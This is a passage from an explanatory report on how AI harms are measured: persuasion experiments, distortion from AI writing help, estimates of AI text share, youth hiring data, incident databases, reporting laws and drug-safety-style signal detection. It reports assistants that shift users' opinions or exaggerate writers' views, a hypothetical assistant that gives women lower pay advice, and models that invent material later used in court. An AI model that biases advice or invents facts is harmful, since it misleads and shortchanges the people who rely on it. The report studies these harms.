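The main limit of these experiments is that the researchers planted the bias. The results show that a slanted assistant can change opinions, but not how slanted real products are. The researchers also measured opinions only in the short term, so it is unclear whether the shift fades within weeks or grows with repeated use. They didn't measure votes. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could flip an election, which may be true but wasn't tested.

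Researchers can run a smaller experiment if they deliberately give the assistant a strong bias. If opinions vary with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, an 80% chance of detecting a half-point shift requires about 90 people per group, while a shift of 0.05 points requires about 9,000. An assistant with a mild, accidental slant could plausibly cause a shift that small, which would still matter across hundreds of millions of users.

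### Writing help without a planted bias

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI help gives readers a false impression of the writer. The researchers used ordinary models with no instruction to take sides.

In the main study, 1,501 British adults each gave their views on three political proposals, first as a rating from 0 to 100, then as bullet points, then as a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT turned one of these three versions into a new paragraph, which the writer could edit until it reflected their opinion. Then 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. The study compared each AI-assisted paragraph with the writer's own.

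| Readers' impression | Change with AI help |
|---|---|
| How informative the text was | +23.4 points out of 100 |
| How confident the writer seemed | +7.8 points |
| How extreme the writer's opinion seemed | +4.5 points |
| How angry the writer seemed | −3.7 points |
| Odds of seeming better educated | × 5.3 |
| Odds of seeming to have a higher income | × 4.4 |

All three models distorted impressions in much the same way. The distortion was smaller, but still present, when the model only improved or rewrote a finished paragraph.

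Writers liked some of these changes, such as seeming clearer, but most didn't want to seem more extreme. Even so, they edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs and preferred 63% of them to their own. In a follow-up study, a warning that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme had no reliable effect on either figure. Röttger and colleagues then cut the exaggeration by about half by generating several paragraphs and automatically picking the one closest to the writer's own stance, but the share of writers who preferred the AI version fell from 59% to 49%. A company that made the same fix might therefore lose users to a competitor that didn't.

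The false impressions also affected readers' behavior and opinions. In a game played for real money, readers entrusted AI-assisted writers with 1.56p more, out of 20p, than they entrusted to unassisted writers. AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale. Both effects were larger where AI had changed readers' impressions of the writer more. People who write without AI may therefore be trusted less than those who use it, and would have no way of knowing. How far this applies outside the study is uncertain, since people may edit a job application more carefully than a paragraph for researchers.

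### Measuring AI use across many texts

In these experiments the researchers knew who had used AI. Elsewhere they usually don't know, and they often can't tell from a single text. A large collection of texts, however, can reveal roughly how much of it came from AI. If α is the share of AI texts in the collection, the frequency of any given word should be

observed = (1 − α) × human + α × AI

Suppose a word appears in 1% of human texts, 5% of AI texts and 1.8% of the collection. Then

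α = (1.8 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 20%

A word that is more common in AI texts is still a poor guide to whether any single text came from AI. For example, if 200 of 1,000 texts come from AI, and the word appears in 10 of those and in 8 of the 800 written by people, then 10 of the 18 texts containing the word come from AI. A teacher who accused every pupil who used the word would be wrong 44% of the time and would miss 190 of the 200 AI texts.

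Researchers normally use many words at once. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), a study of scientific papers and peer reviews, describes a widely used method developed by Liang and colleagues. Researchers count words in human texts and in AI paraphrases of those texts. From these counts they calculate how probable each sentence *x* would be if a person had written it, *P*(*x*), and if AI had, *Q*(*x*). They then find the value of α that maximises

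*L*(α) = Σ log[(1 − α)*P*(*x*) + α*Q*(*x*)]

where the sum runs over all the sentences in the collection. This is the share of AI writing that makes the observed sentences most probable. Earlier tests put the method's error below 3.5%, according to *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026).

The estimate can be further off if the reference texts don't match the collection. If human authors in some field use the example word in 1.4% of their texts instead of 1%, the same observed 1.8% implies that α is only 11%. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) tests for this by comparing estimates from one pooled human baseline with estimates from a separate baseline for each country and field. The AI frequencies also vary with the model and the prompt, so *Beyond Via* (2026) estimates the shares of several models and prompts together.

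Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, detected LLM-assisted writing without AI reference texts. They adapted their method from studies of excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic, which compare actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. Using 15.1 million biomedical abstracts, they projected each word's 2024 frequency from its frequency in 2021 and 2022. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as projected. The share of abstracts containing "potential", already a common word, was 5.2 percentage points higher than projected.

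The excess gives a minimum for AI use. Rearranging the mixture formula gives

observed − human = α × (AI − human)

The difference in brackets can't be more than 1, so α must be at least as large as the excess. This minimum can be far below the true value, as in the worked example, where the excess is 0.8 percentage points and α is 20%. Kobak and colleagues therefore counted abstracts that contained at least one of several telltale words. A set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave an excess of 13.4 points, and a separate set of 291 rarer words gave 13.6. They concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024, or more than 200,000 papers a year. By the same measure, the vocabulary of COVID-19 had an excess of 6.9 points in 2021.

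The minimum was about 5% for papers from the UK and 20% for papers from China. Scientists in China may use AI more, or native English speakers may be better at deleting words that sound unnatural. The method also can't separate scientists who used a language model from those who picked up its vocabulary by reading. Kobak and colleagues think picking up vocabulary has a much smaller effect. If they are wrong, the share of papers written with a language model's help could be below 13.5%.

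None of this establishes harm. A scientist writing in a second language may have used AI to correct the grammar, which probably helped everyone. Researchers can estimate exposure from word counts, but to find harm they also need to measure an outcome, such as the number of errors in the papers.

### Loss of variety

Variety is one outcome that researchers can measure in the texts themselves. Kobak and colleagues worry that AI-written introductions on a topic will all contain the same ideas and references. Each introduction might be good, so neither its author nor its readers would have anything to complain about. Only someone who compared many of them would notice the loss of variety.

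There is some evidence of such narrowing. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) found that AI-generated texts used a narrower range of rare and specialised words than human texts. In the study of political paragraphs, AI help made readers' impressions of different writers more alike on 22 of 29 measures. For instance, the standard deviation of how confident writers seemed fell from 24.1 to 20.5 points.

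Much of that narrowing came from weaker writers catching up. People whose own paragraphs sounded unconfident gained 18.3 points with AI help, while those who already sounded confident gained only 2.6. The first group may welcome the help, but employers who read cover letters lose a clue about which applicants know what they are talking about, and applicants who do know lose a way to show it. Röttger and colleagues point out that employers may already be turning to other evidence for this reason.

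A loss of variety in ideas would matter more than a loss of variety in style. Scientists who use AI propose less distinctive ideas for US federal research grants, according to a headline on the news site PsyPost. But scientists choose whether to use AI, and those with less distinctive ideas may use it more. Researchers also may not know who used it. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) infers AI use in grant abstracts from shifts in word frequency. An experiment could settle whether AI makes proposals less distinctive by randomly choosing which scientists get AI help, although few scientists would want chance to decide how they prepare a grant application.

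### Vacancies that were never opened

If a company gives its junior work to an AI system instead of advertising a job, nobody is rejected, so the people who might have applied don't know they missed out. Researchers have nowhere to send matched résumés and could detect the loss only in employment statistics.

The best-known attempt to find it is Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. They used American payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month, and sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by a language model. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If it stood at 100 in both at the start, it ended at 89 and 110, so young workers in exposed jobs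 were

1 − 89/110 = 19%

below where they would have been if they had kept pace. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers had not started to dismiss more young people from exposed jobs but were hiring fewer of them. Total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9%, so the overall figure would hardly have worried anyone.

In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since the end of 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. In November, Statistics Canada reported that young people might be finding it harder to get a job but that AI was not necessarily to blame (CityNews, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, 2026). Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen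 in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, November 2026). In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the United States that summer.

| Study | Country | What it measured | Result for young people |
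|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | United States | Employment in exposed jobs | 19% below less exposed peers |
| Bergeaud and colleagues | France | New permanent contracts | Larger fall in exposed jobs |
| Statistics Canada | Canada | Hiring | Little evidence that AI caused the fall |
| Fairlie and Wu | United States | Unemployment of recent graduates | No significant rise |

These results are compatible. A graduate who wanted to write software and now works in a shop is missing from the exposed jobs but doesn't count as unemployed. The general fall in Canadian hiring suggests a cause other than AI, but AI could still have made the fall slightly worse in some occupations.

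The main dispute is over what caused the gap in jobs exposed to AI, because those jobs also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared employment growth for young workers in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, then adjusted for some of these differences.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
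| Working from home | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

With all three adjustments, the 95% confidence interval runs from a shortfall of about 19 points to a gain of about 3, so the gap is no longer statistically significant. Whether to adjust for education is the hardest choice. If something other than AI hurt the market for graduates, the adjustment rightly removes its effect. But AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

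Remote work is another possible cause. Dobson's *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (2026) reports research suggesting that working from home weakens employers' incentive to hire young people. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) points out that jobs people can do from home are also easier to automate, so both explanations predict losses in many of the same jobs. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence linking unemployment in 2026 to the availability of remote work.

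The timing doesn't establish whether AI caused the fall in hiring either. Exposed and unexposed jobs had already followed different paths around the pandemic. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other studies found similar falls in hiring in the US and the UK beginning in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only about a month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue, however, that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. They also found that the losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, not those where it mainly assists workers. Interest rates and remote work don't obviously explain that pattern. They still describe their results in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) as "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates".

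The size of the gap can also mislead. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and AI causes ten to move from the first group to the second. The groups now number 90 and 110, an 18% gap, although only ten people have moved and nobody is out of work. Some of the 19% gap could have arisen this way.

Economists could instead compare companies that adopt AI with companies that don't. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) studies what happens to the demand for workers after companies in 41 countries adopt AI. But companies choose whether to adopt it, and a growing company may hire more people for unrelated reasons. A company may also stop hiring juniors because it expects to use AI it hasn't yet bought. In France, total employment at companies reporting intensive AI use did not differ significantly from that at other companies, and fewer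 people were leaving their jobs. Fewer departures mean fewer posts to fill, which may explain some of the missing vacancies.

In American payroll data, young people have clearly lost ground in jobs exposed to AI, and AI is a plausible cause of part of the loss. Nobody can yet say how large that part is, and an unemployed 23-year-old cannot find out whether AI is the reason they don't have a job.

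### When nearly everyone uses the same system

An experiment can show that an AI system caused a change, but each one answers only a narrow question. Röttger and colleagues needed almost 23,000 participants and a year of studies to examine one kind of writing in one country. The autocomplete experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were long out of date by the time the results appeared in a journal in March 2026. Employment statistics cover far more people and don't depend on anyone noticing a harm, but they don't establish what caused it.

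Both approaches become harder to use as more people use the same system. The few people who don't use it may be unusual in other ways, and they are still exposed indirectly, since they read what users write and compete with them for jobs. Suppose an assistant moves its users' opinions by 0.5 points, and non-users move by 0.3 points because they read articles and posts written with its help. Comparing the two groups would give an effect of 0.2 points, less than half its true size. Random assignment doesn't correct this underestimate, because taking the assistant away from one person doesn't remove AI-assisted text from the news they read. Researchers could assign whole schools or towns instead, but they would need a great many.

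AI companies are in a better position to run experiments. A company with 100 million users could keep a random 1% of them on the old version of a model for six months. This comparison group of a million people would be more than twice the 431,000 needed to distinguish a harm rate of 0.12% from one of 0.10%. But the company would still have to link its chat logs to salary or health records to find most of the harms that matter. The comparison would also miss any harm that the old and new versions cause equally.

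## Incident databases and mandatory incident reports

An incident database is a public collection of separate harmful events involving AI. Unlike audits and experiments, it can record harms that nobody thought to look for. The idea comes from aviation, where specialists investigate each crash and publish their findings so that the whole industry can learn from them. AI has no equivalent investigators. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) explains that AI incident databases rely on material that is already public, mainly journalism, which rarely contains enough technical detail to help another developer avoid the same fault.

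### Three public databases

Anyone can submit an incident to the AI Incident Database (AIID), whose editors review submissions before publishing them. The AIAAIC repository, whose initials stand for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies", works the same way. The OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is largely automatic. A news service supplies articles grouped by event, and language models sort the events into incidents, hazards that could plausibly have led to harm, and irrelevant events.

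| | AIID | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | An event of alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated | A sudden event that becomes public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis | An event or series of events in which AI leads, directly or indirectly, to certain harms |
| Source of entries | Public submissions, reviewed by editors | Public submissions, reviewed by editors | News articles, sorted by language models |
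| Size | 1,460 incidents in mid-2026 | 905 incidents in May 2024 | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in mid-2026 |

The AIAAIC figure comes from *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025), and the other two come from Mengesha and colleagues. A more recent total comes from *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which merged all three databases in September 2026 and counted 9,001 distinct incidents since 2016. Of these, 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC, and the other 6,129 were only in the OECD monitor.

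To merge the databases, the researchers first removed OECD entries in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part. They then grouped entries with similar wording and dates no more than 45 days apart, and used a language model to decide which ones described the same event. When a match was uncertain, the model had to keep the entries separate, because wrongly merging two incidents would erase one of them, which is worse than leaving a duplicate.

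The number of entries in a database is a poor guide to the number of people harmed. The OECD monitor groups articles within a rolling window of four days, so a lawsuit filed months after an accident can appear as a second incident. The AIID's editors add later articles to the existing entry, but a single entry may cover one victim or hundreds.

The AIID also depends on a small number of volunteers. Agarwal and Nene found that four named people had submitted about half of its incidents by May 2024. Two years later, according to Mengesha and colleagues, 123 named contributors accounted for 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Most of these contributors come across an article about an incident and submit it.

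Few of the incidents in these databases come from the companies involved. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the companies' securities filings and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) examined 480 AIID incidents and found only 24 that an organisation's own monitoring had detected. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts had revealed the rest. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that companies may well catch and fix many other problems that never become public.

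### Six filters between a harm and the record

The reporting equation in the section on detecting harm from data only covers an event up to the point when somebody reports it. Mengesha and colleagues go further and describe six filters an event must pass before a public database includes it.

1. **Detection.** The harm occurs and someone is able to detect it.
2. **Attribution.** Someone recognises it as a failure of an AI system.
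3. **Recording.** Someone makes a record of the harm, and the record survives.
4. **Disclosure.** The record reaches a person who reports it.
5. **Capture.** The database picks up the report.
6. **Scope.** The report fits the database's definition of an incident.

The losses multiply. If each filter let through half of all harms, only 1 in 64 would reach the database.

Mengesha and colleagues expect incident databases to favour events that are sudden, dramatic and clearly caused by AI, especially if the victims speak English and complain loudly. One such event occurred in 2025, when a weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. This event was easy to record because the harm was obvious, the software had raised the alert, and the story was bound to make the news.

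The lower pay advice probably fails at the first filter. A woman who became suspicious and compared her answer with a man's would still have to rule out chance, save the conversation, and persuade a journalist that $58,800 is newsworthy. Mengesha and colleagues give a similar example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. Nobody harmed can afford to pursue a claim, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has described the pattern.

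Diffuse harms sometimes enter incident databases after a researcher has found them by other means. The merged collection includes a 2020 study of speech recognition systems made by Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. A person whose phone kept mishearing them would have had no way to know about this gap, and might have blamed a bad microphone. An audit detected the harm, and the databases preserved the finding and made it easier to look up.

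### Harm that is not an event

Some harms don't fit incident databases' definitions of an incident, however much publicity they get. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) analysed 499 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC. They note that both databases define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC also requires it to be sudden. A harm that builds up over months or years, such as a gradual loss of critical thinking, is therefore unlikely to appear in either.

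Editors can be flexible about what counts as an event. Publication of the study gave the speech recognition gap a date and a headline, even though the gap was not a single event. AIAAIC also accepts controversies, and the OECD's definition allows for a "series of events". But in practice the OECD monitor still starts from clusters of news stories published within days of each other, which makes it poorly suited to finding harms that happen slowly.

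*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a study of 1,331 child-related incidents, suggests what this selection does. It drew 1,143 incidents from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. In 447 of them, about a third, the main harm to the child was sexualisation or sexual exploitation, often through fake nude images. In 79, it was addiction or compulsive use. The study also had categories for desensitisation, loss of creativity and erosion of trust in public information, but no incidents were assigned to them.

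An empty category could mean that the harm is rare, or that it is slow and goes unreported. The researchers warn against reading their ranking as a measure of what harms children most. Their method also hides some slow harms, because they gave each incident only one code for harm to the individual. One entry concerns a 14-year-old who talked with a companion chatbot for months before dying by suicide. They coded the harm as loss of life, the outcome that made the news. Another teenager might withdraw from friends over the same number of months without any event that a journalist would report.

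### A test against compulsory crash reports

It is usually impossible to check how well a news-based database tracks real harm, because nobody knows the true number of harmful events. Self-driving cars in California are an exception. Companies that test them on public roads must report each collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, and must also report how many miles their cars drive. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared these reports with the AIID's self-driving incidents over 85 months. (The dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, cover only 74 months, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

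The AIID recorded at most four incidents a month, while the DMV recorded up to 22 collisions. The gap matters because the two counts hardly rose and fell together. Their correlation was 0.123, so one series accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Because news takes time to appear, the researchers also shifted the series by up to six months in either direction. The strongest correlation was 0.199, at a lag of two months, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

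The researchers then asked whether they could at least use the AIID to identify what stage a problem had reached. They borrowed the idea from epidemiology, where health agencies with unreliable case counts still have to decide whether an outbreak is growing or under control. Their six phases run from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". They used fixed rules to assign each month to a phase based on how high the incident count was and whether it was rising, and applied these rules separately to the AIID and DMV data.

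The two sources agreed on the phase in 13 of 85 months (15.3%). Chance alone would produce agreement in about eight months (9.7%). That figure comes from multiplying the two sources' shares of months in each phase, then adding the products for all six phases. "No evidenced occurrence" adds nothing to the sum because the DMV data had no months in that phase, compared with 54% of months in the AIID data.

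Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a fraction of the most it could exceed it by. Let *p*ₒ be the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.056 / 0.903 ≈ 0.062

A kappa of 0.062 is very poor, since 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The AIID data also missed three of the five abrupt changes that a standard detection method found in the DMV data, and contained one that the DMV data did not.

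The test is somewhat unfair to the AIID. Its series seems to include crashes of supervised Teslas and a few crashes outside California, so the two sources didn't cover quite the same crashes. The AIID also had no incidents in 46 of the months, while the DMV had some in every month, so the two could have agreed at most 46% of the time. But crashes should be an easy case for a news-based database, because they are sudden and visible, and reporters were closely watching the few companies involved. If news coverage can't track the monthly rise and fall of car crashes, it is very unlikely to track a slight bias in salary advice.

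Abraham and colleagues reply that the problem is applying fixed rules to the counts, and that an expert who reads the entries can still learn something useful. To show this, they set aside the Teslas, concentrated on California, and assumed that companies don't knowingly make their cars more dangerous, so that risk depends mainly on how much the cars drive. Three entries then stood out. Waymo's first recorded incident in the state came in February 2016. A crash in June 2022 marked the expansion of its rival Cruise. In October 2023 a Cruise car struck a pedestrian and dragged them 20 feet, after which Cruise left the market. The researchers say this reasoning recovered two of the most important shifts in the DMV data.

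The demonstration is only moderately convincing. The nearest turning points in the DMV data were in December 2021 and August 2023, six months and two months from the Cruise entries. The researchers had also analysed the DMV data, so this was not a blind test by an independent panel. As they acknowledge, they identified changes in how widely companies deployed the cars, not in how dangerous each car was. An expert can identify changes in deployment for a few companies running marked cars in known cities, but would struggle to do so for a chatbot, whose uses outsiders can't see.

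### What the databases are good for

A single well-documented incident can show how a harm comes about, even if the database can't show how often it happens. In several of the incidents that Li and colleagues studied, someone presented false information from an AI system in court. Each case required both the model to invent the information and the person using it not to check it. An audit of the model alone would find only the first problem. Richards and colleagues describe how a researcher used public reports to identify 24 separate sources of risk after a self-driving car killed a pedestrian for the first time. They add that official investigators had published an unusual amount about the case.

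Incident databases can also show who is harmed. Most of the incidents Li and colleagues examined harmed people who weren't using the AI system, such as the subjects of fake images. A company that takes reports only from its own users would not hear from these people.

Once someone has removed duplicates and false allegations, the databases also provide a minimum for the true amount of harm. People working in government told Mengesha and colleagues that even a minimum would help them assess risks and explain them to other departments. For self-driving cars, the minimum is fairly informative. The AIID had 75 incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, while American manufacturers and operators reported 537 to the federal road safety agency in 2024 alone. For diffuse harms, the minimum can be almost useless. For example, only a handful of cases involving chatbots and self-harm were recorded,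 compared with an estimate in the millions.

Lawmakers respond to recorded incidents, though not in proportion to the harm. Richards and colleagues studied what happened after 962 AIID incidents. Deepfakes, whose makers are often unknown, seemed to produce the strongest demands for new laws. Incidents in which a large technology company had both built and run the system led to few formal responses, even though the responsible company was known. Tentative evidence also suggested that organisations got more substantial responses than individual victims did. These patterns come from incidents covered in the news, so they may not hold for AI incidents in general.

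That influence can exceed what the evidence supports. In early 2026 the AIID stated in a blog post that deepfake fraud had become "a default business model". Four days later, as Abraham and colleagues recount, the *Guardian* reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. The claim may be right, but the *Guardian* had presented a blog post based on collected news stories as a finding about how common the fraud was.

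### Laws that require incident reports

The California comparison suggests that requiring companies to report incidents would help. Several laws now require this for AI systems in general, but each covers a limited set of companies and harms.

| Law | Who must report | What counts | Who receives the reports | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health or property, violations of fundamental rights | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | Little practical effect until December 2027 |
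| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | The AI Office | In force |
| California's SB 53 | A few developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control over a model | State authorities | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | A few developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control over a model | State authorities | Takes effect in January 2027 |

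Mengesha and colleagues report that none of these laws requires the reports to be made public. As of May 2026, they knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports of AI incidents in general, although some products, such as self-driving cars, have their own rules.

The EU has postponed some of the rules that Article 73 depends on. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that it postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, in sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. These will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. Article 73 is in a different chapter,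 so the postponement does not directly cover it. But Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are among those postponed, so companies will probably have little to report under it before December 2027.

According to ComplexDiscovery, the delay did not affect oversight of general-purpose models or the AI Office's full enforcement role, which both kept the original date of 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office will receive the serious incident reports about these systems. If a start-up builds a recruitment tool on another company's model, its reports will normally go to a national authority instead. Mengesha and colleagues point out that no one has a duty to combine the two sets of reports. A fault in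 a widely used model could therefore appear as one or two unexplained cases in each of several countries.

Outsiders can't tell how well companies comply. Mumtaz and colleagues found no sign of formal reporting in 82.9% of the AIID incidents they considered serious enough for Article 73. This is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because the incidents date back to 2020, before the Act existed, and a confidential report to a regulator would not appear in a news story.

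American securities law requires companies to disclose risks publicly, but only those that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies' filings mentioned the type of risk behind each of the 1,901 incidents they had matched. In half the cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. The filings covered 67% of incidents in which a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but only 2% of those involving damage to society, such as to the information people rely on or to democratic processes. A system failure costs the company money, whereas damage spread across the public usually doesn't. In the speech recognition case, Microsoft had warned investors that datasets might contain biased information, but none of the five companies' filings mentioned that a system might work less well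 for some groups than for others.

### Whether the pay advice would count

Nobody could submit the pay-advice example to a database until someone had discovered the gap. Once an audit had made headlines, the OECD's definition would fit the example best, because it covers indirect harm and harm from a series of events. The AIID would probably accept it too, as an alleged harm supported by a published study. AIAAIC might have to list it as a controversy, because the loss was not sudden. Each database would then have one entry for 5 million women, and that entry would count the same in its totals as the bag-of-crisps incident.

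The laws would be harder to apply. California's and New York's would almost certainly not cover this harm, because the loss would total $6 billion a year but be spread across millions of slightly low salaries, with no catastrophe, security breach or loss of control. Article 73 would probably not cover a chatbot that advises job applicants, because it is not obviously a high-risk system. Once the postponed rules apply, Article 73 could cover an employer's tool that used the same model to assess candidates.

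Article 55 is the best candidate. The model behind such a popular assistant might well count as posing systemic risk, and equal treatment of men and women is a fundamental right in the EU. The provider could still argue that a 2% difference in advice, which users are free to ignore, does not violate anyone's rights. No individual woman's $1,200 loss would look like serious harm to property, and the law does not clearly require a company to add the losses together.

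The provider would also have to know about the gap to report it. The EU's rules require some monitoring after release, under Article 72 for high-risk systems and a code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models, but Mengesha and colleagues note that neither specifies how companies should analyse the data. A provider could probably meet its monitoring duties without ever comparing the salaries its assistant suggests to women with those it suggests to men.

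## Adverse event reporting on the model of drug safety

Medicines regulators can learn of harms that never make the news through adverse event reports, which record that something bad happened after someone used a product, whether or not the product caused it. For example, a doctor can file one when a patient develops a rash after starting a new drug. Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harm after they go on sale, relies on these reports because trials before approval usually involve a few thousand people and can easily miss a reaction that affects one in 20,000. Several groups of researchers want governments or companies to collect similar reports about AI.

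### From a report to a signal

Regulators call the system "spontaneous reporting" because they wait for doctors, patients and manufacturers to send reports. Staff remove duplicates and translate each description into standard terms, so that "threw up" and "vomiting" count as the same event. Software then flags any drug that appears unusually often in reports of one kind of event, and doctors read the flagged cases. If they still suspect the drug, researchers have to study the link, for example by comparing the medical records of people who took the drug with those of people who didn't. The drug may then get a new warning on its packet or be withdrawn.

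The computer's part of this is disproportionality analysis. Regulators often don't know how many people took a drug, or what share of the reactions anyone reported, so they can't calculate a rate. Instead they compare reports with other reports. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, proposed a simple way to do this. Suppose a regulator has 22,000 reports about AI models, and some of them mention a user who stopped taking prescribed medicine after a conversation. (The figures are invented.)

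| | Reports that mention the event | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under study | *a* = 40 | *b* = 1,960 | 2,000 |
| All other models | *c* = 100 | *d* = 19,900 | 20,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio is

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = (40 / 2,000) / (100 / 20,000) = 2% / 0.5% = 4

The event therefore makes up four times as large a share of the reports about this model as of the reports about the others. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the Use of Statistical Signal Detection Methods* (2006), a consultation draft, gives a formula for the uncertainty. The standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is

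*s* = √[1/*a* + 1/*c* − 1/(*a* + *b*) − 1/(*c* + *d*)] ≈ 0.186

Dividing and multiplying the ratio by *e*^(1.96*s*), about 1.44, gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 5.8. Under the draft's rule, a pair counts as a signal if it has at least three cases and the lower end of the interval is at least 1, so this pair is a signal. It also meets the criteria that Evans and colleagues used, which require at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4 (here about 65).

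Evans and colleagues tried their method on British reports about 15 newly marketed drugs and got 481 signals. Of these, 70% were reactions doctors already knew about, 13% probably came from the disease the drug was treating, and 17%, or about 82, needed further evaluation. The known reactions show that the method finds real effects. Nobody has a comparable list of established side effects for a chatbot, so it would be harder to tell whether a method for detecting its harms was working.

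### Why a signal is not a rate or a proof

The formula doesn't include the number of users. Suppose 100 million people used the model in the example and another 100 million used its rivals. The model's users would have sent 0.4 reports of the event per million people, and the rivals' users 1 per million. The ratio is still 4, because the model's users reported everything else even less often by comparison. This may be because the model is better in other respects or because its report button is hard to find.

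The ratio also can't detect a harm that every product causes equally. If all assistants suggested lower salaries to women and a few women complained, those complaints would make up about the same share of each assistant's reports, so the ratio would be close to 1. This problem is more serious for AI than for medicines because rival models often make similar judgements. The European Medicines Agency warns of a related problem called masking, in which one product has so many reports of an event that they hide the signal for others.

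Even a real excess of an event doesn't establish its cause, because one product's users may already differ from another's. A newspaper story about one model can also prompt its users to report things that users of other models ignore. For these reasons, the European draft says that doctors should always assess a signal, and that the absence of a signal doesn't rule out a harm.

### Thalidomide and rofecoxib

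Two drug disasters show which harms doctors and patients can notice. Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave for morning sickness, went on sale in West Germany in 1957. It harmed roughly 10,000 babies, many of whom had shortened or missing limbs. In December 1961 the Australian obstetrician William McBride wrote to *The Lancet* that almost 20% of the babies he had seen whose mothers took the drug had multiple severe abnormalities. He put the usual rate of congenital abnormalities at about 1.5%. The German paediatrician Widukind Lenz had independently come to suspect the drug, and its manufacturer had withdrawn it in West Germany in November.

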